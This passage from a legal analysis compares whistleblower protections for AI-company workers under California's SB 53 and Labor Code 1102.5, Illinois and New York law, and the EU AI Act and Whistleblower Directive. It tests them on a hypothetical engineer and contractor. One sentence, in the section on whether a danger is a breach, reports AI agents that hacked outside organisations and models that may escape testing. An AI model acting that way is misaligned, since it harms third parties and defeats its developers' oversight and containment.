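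Encode, one of three groups the California Legislature lists as sponsors of the bill, defended the result. Its vice president Sunny Gandhi argued that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The worry about leaks is reasonable, but SB 53 already addresses it by protecting only reports made to managers or government and by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law. It is hard to see why a product engineer who reports a bioweapons risk to the Attorney General threatens trade secrets more than a safety researcher who does the same.

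The text of SB 53 supports protection for reports made before harm occurs. Covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk". When the newspaper asked Wiener whether a worker could report before harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after". The investigation therefore overstates its case when it says that SB 53 mostly protects workers only after someone has been hurt, and when its comparison table marks reports before harm occurs as "not protected". It confuses the definition of catastrophic risk with that of critical safety incident. Most types of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that term only determines which employees are covered.

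Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, objected more persuasively that a worker would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Reasonable cause is a lower bar, but employees would still need grounds for estimating the damage from a disaster that hasn't happened.

### The older law that covers everyone else

Employees outside the safety team can still rely on Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026) shows that the law protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal law or regulation. The report can go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

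SB 53 made this old law much more useful by giving AI companies new legal duties whose violation employees can report. If a large developer publishes a promise to test its models for bioweapons risk and then skips the test, any employee can report it, including one in marketing. Any employee can also report a misleading safety statement or an incident the company hid from the state. SB 53 confirms that employees outside its definition of "covered employee" keep these rights. The September amendments therefore did the most damage to contractors, and to ordinary employees who know of a danger that breaks no rule.

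A lawsuit against xAI shows how hard it can be to bring a safety warning under section 1102.5. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), the engineer Devin Kim repeatedly warned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, might help people make bombs or biological weapons. He says his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, replied that "AI safety is useless" and fired him on 15 September 2025, the week Kim planned to present his safety work to the company's leaders. No court has yet tested Kim's allegations.

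Kim lost his job before SB 53 became law, and none of his five claims relies on it. Because section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation, his lawyers argue that his warnings concerned possible breaches of weapons, consumer protection and other laws. Under the Grassley bill, he could have argued more simply that he told his supervisor about a danger and the company failed to respond. SB 53 might have helped with the bioweapons warnings, but Kim ran a research tools team, so xAI could have disputed that he was a covered employee.

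### The first year under SB 53

No retaliation lawsuit based on SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public by early December 2026. It is hard to tell from this how many employees have used the section, because their reports are confidential and the Attorney General does not have to start publishing anonymised annual figures until 1 January 2027.

The best-known accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 required companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said the wording of its safety framework had been ambiguous. Fortune reported that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny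 an investigation. An OpenAI employee who suspected the same violation could have reported it under section 1102.5, whatever their job.

OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. An employee who had reported it to the state would therefore have struggled to identify a breach of SB 53, and would have needed to show a catastrophic risk or find another law OpenAI had broken. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

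### The engineer and the contractor in California

California law would probably not protect either of the two people in the test case, who told a Senate committee about a model that could help attackers disable hospital networks.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product engineer | Covered | Probably not a covered employee | Covered |
| The contractor | Covered only if working on critical-harm risks | Not covered | Not covered |
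| A lawful release that risks $200 million in damage | Fails, as the damage is under $500 million | Fails, as the damage is under $1 billion and humans direct the attacks | Fails, as there is no violation |
| Telling a Senate committee | Fails | Unclear | Allowed if the committee is holding an inquiry |

If the likely damage had been $600 million, SB 1047 would have protected the engineer for going to the Attorney General instead. Under SB 53, a higher damage estimate makes no difference, because human attackers would be using the model. The engineer's best option today would be to look for a commitment the company has broken. If the company is a large frontier developer and its safety framework requires a cyberattack test that it never ran, the engineer could report that under section 1102.5, but the contractor could not.

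The Grassley bill would cover both of them, whatever kind of company they worked for. It would also provide double back pay, a remedy with no equivalent in SB 53.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois has largely copied California, while New York's general whistleblower law is closer to the Grassley bill. Bullock lists Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, among the existing state laws on catastrophic AI risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the act's whistleblower rules as similar to SB 53's, with a notice of rights and an anonymous channel for covered employees. Under New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, whistleblowers rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies in every industry and covers former employees and individual contractors. Section 740 protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the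 public health or safety", including reports to Congress, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. If the engineer and the contractor worked in New York instead of San Francisco and had first raised the hospital risk with a manager, both would probably have a claim.

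## What does EU law give someone who reports a breach of the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), as the EU has no whistleblower law written for AI. The directive covers more kinds of people than the Grassley bill would, and it sometimes protects those who go to the press. Its main weakness for AI workers is that it protects only reports of breaches of EU law, and some of the most worrying things an AI company can do may not be breaches.

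### When the protection began

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". Article 87 has no start date of its own, so it took effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a few days earlier but did not change that date or Article 87.

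A worker punished for a report made before August is in a weaker position. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission took the view that protection did not automatically apply before then. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that it did, because the EU Whistleblower Directive already covered product safety and the AI Act is a product safety law.

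The omnibus postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If someone finds that a hiring tool lacks the risk controls the Act will require, there is no breach of those duties to report yet, though the tool may break data protection law, which the directive also covers. The directive extends to breaches that are "very likely to occur", but a court might not apply that to a duty a year away.

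The delay matters much less at frontier developers, because the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission can start enforcing them. Workers can also report breaches of a ban added by the omnibus, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

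### Who can report, and to whom

The directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working for a contractor or supplier. It also protects former staff, job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment, people who help with a report, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation.

Employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and a further three months to tell the person what they are doing about it. They must open the channel to their own workers and may open it to contractors.

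A worker can go straight to an authority that a member state has designated, without using that channel first. The authority has the same deadlines, except that it can take six months in justified cases. People who report to EU bodies, including the Commission's AI Office, qualify for protection on the same terms.

Article 15 of the directive also protects public disclosure, which includes talking to a journalist, in three situations:

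- The person reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

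The Grassley bill has no equivalent to Article 15. But Article 15 covers only disclosures about breaches, so it would not protect an employee who tells a newspaper that the whole industry is moving too fast.

### What happens after retaliation

The directive's list of forbidden retaliation is long. It includes dismissal, bad references, blacklisting and, usefully for contractors, ending a contract for services early.

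A worker who sues has to prove only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This is easier for the worker than the American contributing-factor test, but the directive sets a lower standard of proof for the employer than the Grassley bill does.

Member states must provide interim relief and "full compensation", but they decide how. They must also penalise employers that retaliate, obstruct reports or bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers. People who knowingly report false information face penalties as well.

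The directive is much stronger than the Grassley bill on confidential documents. A person who reasonably believes they must disclose information to reveal a breach isn't liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or revealing a trade secret. An engineer could attach the relevant test results to a report, but would be unwise to copy the entire project folder. The immunity also covers how the person got the information, unless getting it was itself a crime, such as hacking. The directive doesn't override rules on classified information or legal privilege.

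No contract, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes, can waive these rights. A lifelong non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's could not block a public disclosure that met the conditions of Article 15, though it might still block criticism that did not reveal a breach.

### Can a danger be a breach?

If a company knows that one of the most capable AI models could do serious harm on a large scale, and it develops that model but does little about the danger, there is a good argument that it has broken Article 55 of the AI Act and that an employee can report the breach. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is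 a tenth of the SB 53 threshold.

*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that EU officials defend the Act in similar terms, insisting it is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and mitigate risks or face fines and even bans.

A company can meet a duty to mitigate a risk without eliminating it. Suppose it tests a model, adds some safeguards and records why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. An engineer may consider it reckless to accept that risk, but doing so is not obviously illegal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way of meeting these duties. Under the code, developers should hold back a model until all systemic risks are acceptable, as CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains, but the companies write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

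The other difficulty is that the Act may not cover risks that arise before a model goes on the market. The text of the Act published by ETO, a project at the same university, excludes research, testing and development before that point. Yet Article 55 refers to risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model.

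Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that legal experts are asking how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

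This uncertainty is less of a problem for whistleblowers than for regulators. The AI Office has to show that a company broke the Act, while a worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it. When lawyers disagree about Article 55, a worker who takes the broader view will often have such grounds. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. A warning about a dangerous model just before its release would therefore have a good chance of protection, but a warning about distant risks would not.

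### The AI Office's inbox

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to send reports and documents anonymously in any EU language, then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Eucrim lists deadlines of seven working days to acknowledge a report, 14 to decide whether the Office can handle the case, and normally three months to give feedback. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, says only three staff members receive the reports.

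The tool accepts reports that the directive doesn't cover. Its invitation, quoted by AIWI, includes activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they break the Act. Someone who reports a dangerous but lawful activity through the tool may have no protection except anonymity, which is hard to keep when only a few people at a company know about the problem.

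The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool, and AI CERTs, a certification company, found none in early 2026. As a rough comparison, AI CERTs notes that the Commission's channel for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, received 20 reports in 2024. Even a similar number could be useful, since one insider can point regulators to a document they did not know to ask for.

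The AI Office seems to need that help. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

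### The promise in the code of practice

Under Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies should promote a "healthy risk culture", for example by not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This goes further than the directive in that workers do not have to identify a breach, though they need reasonable grounds to think the information is true. Another example, quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), is telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year.

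METR, which evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies the chapter applies to. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

A dismissed worker could not sue under the code. The code gives non-retaliation only as an example of how to promote a healthy culture, so a company could argue that it had done so in other ways. The promise is more likely to matter to the AI Office, which could ask a signatory that fired a whistleblower whether it was following the code.

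### National laws and staff abroad

A directive requires governments to pass certain laws. A worker normally can't use one to sue a private employer, and has to rely on the national law that implements it. All 27 member states had such a law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but a 2024 Commission report had found that several needed to improve their laws' coverage and protection against retaliation. Some national laws list the EU rules that workers may report on, and a list written before the AI Act may leave it out. The worker could argue that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies without any national law, and that Article 87 therefore protects them even if the list omits the Act. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it after losing a job would be risky.

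The directive sets a minimum, and some countries go well beyond it. French law protects reports of a "threat or harm to the general interest", and Irish law protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. Neither requires a breach of the law. German law is closer to the directive and generally requires a breach.

Practical help also varies by country. Belgium offers whistleblowers financial assistance with legal costs. In France, the Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, takes reports and redirects those outside its remit. Ireland has a Protected Disclosures Commissioner, but the country had not named a specialist body to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

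Koivula and Koch read the directive as protecting staff when EU law governs their working relationship, regardless of where the company sells its models. On this reading, it covers people who work in the EU under a non-EU contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. Someone who works in California under a Californian contract can use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI warns that they get no EU protection from retaliation.

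### The engineer and the contractor on two continents

EU law would not help the engineer and the contractor in San Francisco after they told the Senate committee about the hospital risk. They could have written instead to the AI Office, which could have questioned their employer if the company planned to sell the model in Europe. But if the company identified and fired them, they would have to rely on American law. California's general whistleblower law would not help, because it covers violations of state and federal law, not EU law. AIWI notes that some American insiders may qualify for SEC protection, but only if their company misled its shareholders and the insiders follow a separate procedure.

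Even if the pair worked in Paris or Dublin, telling the US Senate would be a mistake, because an American committee is neither a designated authority nor an EU body. Testifying in public might count as a public disclosure, but to be protected they would have to show that the danger was imminent or meet another of Article 15's conditions.

The pair would do much better by going to the AI Office before the release. A frontier developer's new model would almost certainly be above the Article 55 threshold, and the code of practice lists cyberattacks as a systemic risk. The invented case's assumption that no law forbids the release would hold in Europe only if the company had done enough to reduce the risk, so the pair would need evidence that it had not. No fixed minimum applies to the $200 million in likely damage, but the risk would have to be large enough to count as systemic.

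If that argument failed, national law might still protect them. In Paris, they could argue that the release threatens the general interest. They would be safer taking that claim to the Defender of Rights than to an EU body, because French law protects reports to EU bodies only when they concern breaches. In Dublin, they could argue that disabling a hospital's network endangers patients even if nobody is likely to die.

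The engineer could seek about $450,000 for 18 months of lost pay, which would not be doubled as it would under the Grassley bill. A French court could also cancel the dismissal and order the company to take the engineer back. Ireland caps compensation for such dismissals at five years' pay, well above the 18 months lost here. The contractor could claim for the cancelled contract, because the directive treats ending it early as retaliation.
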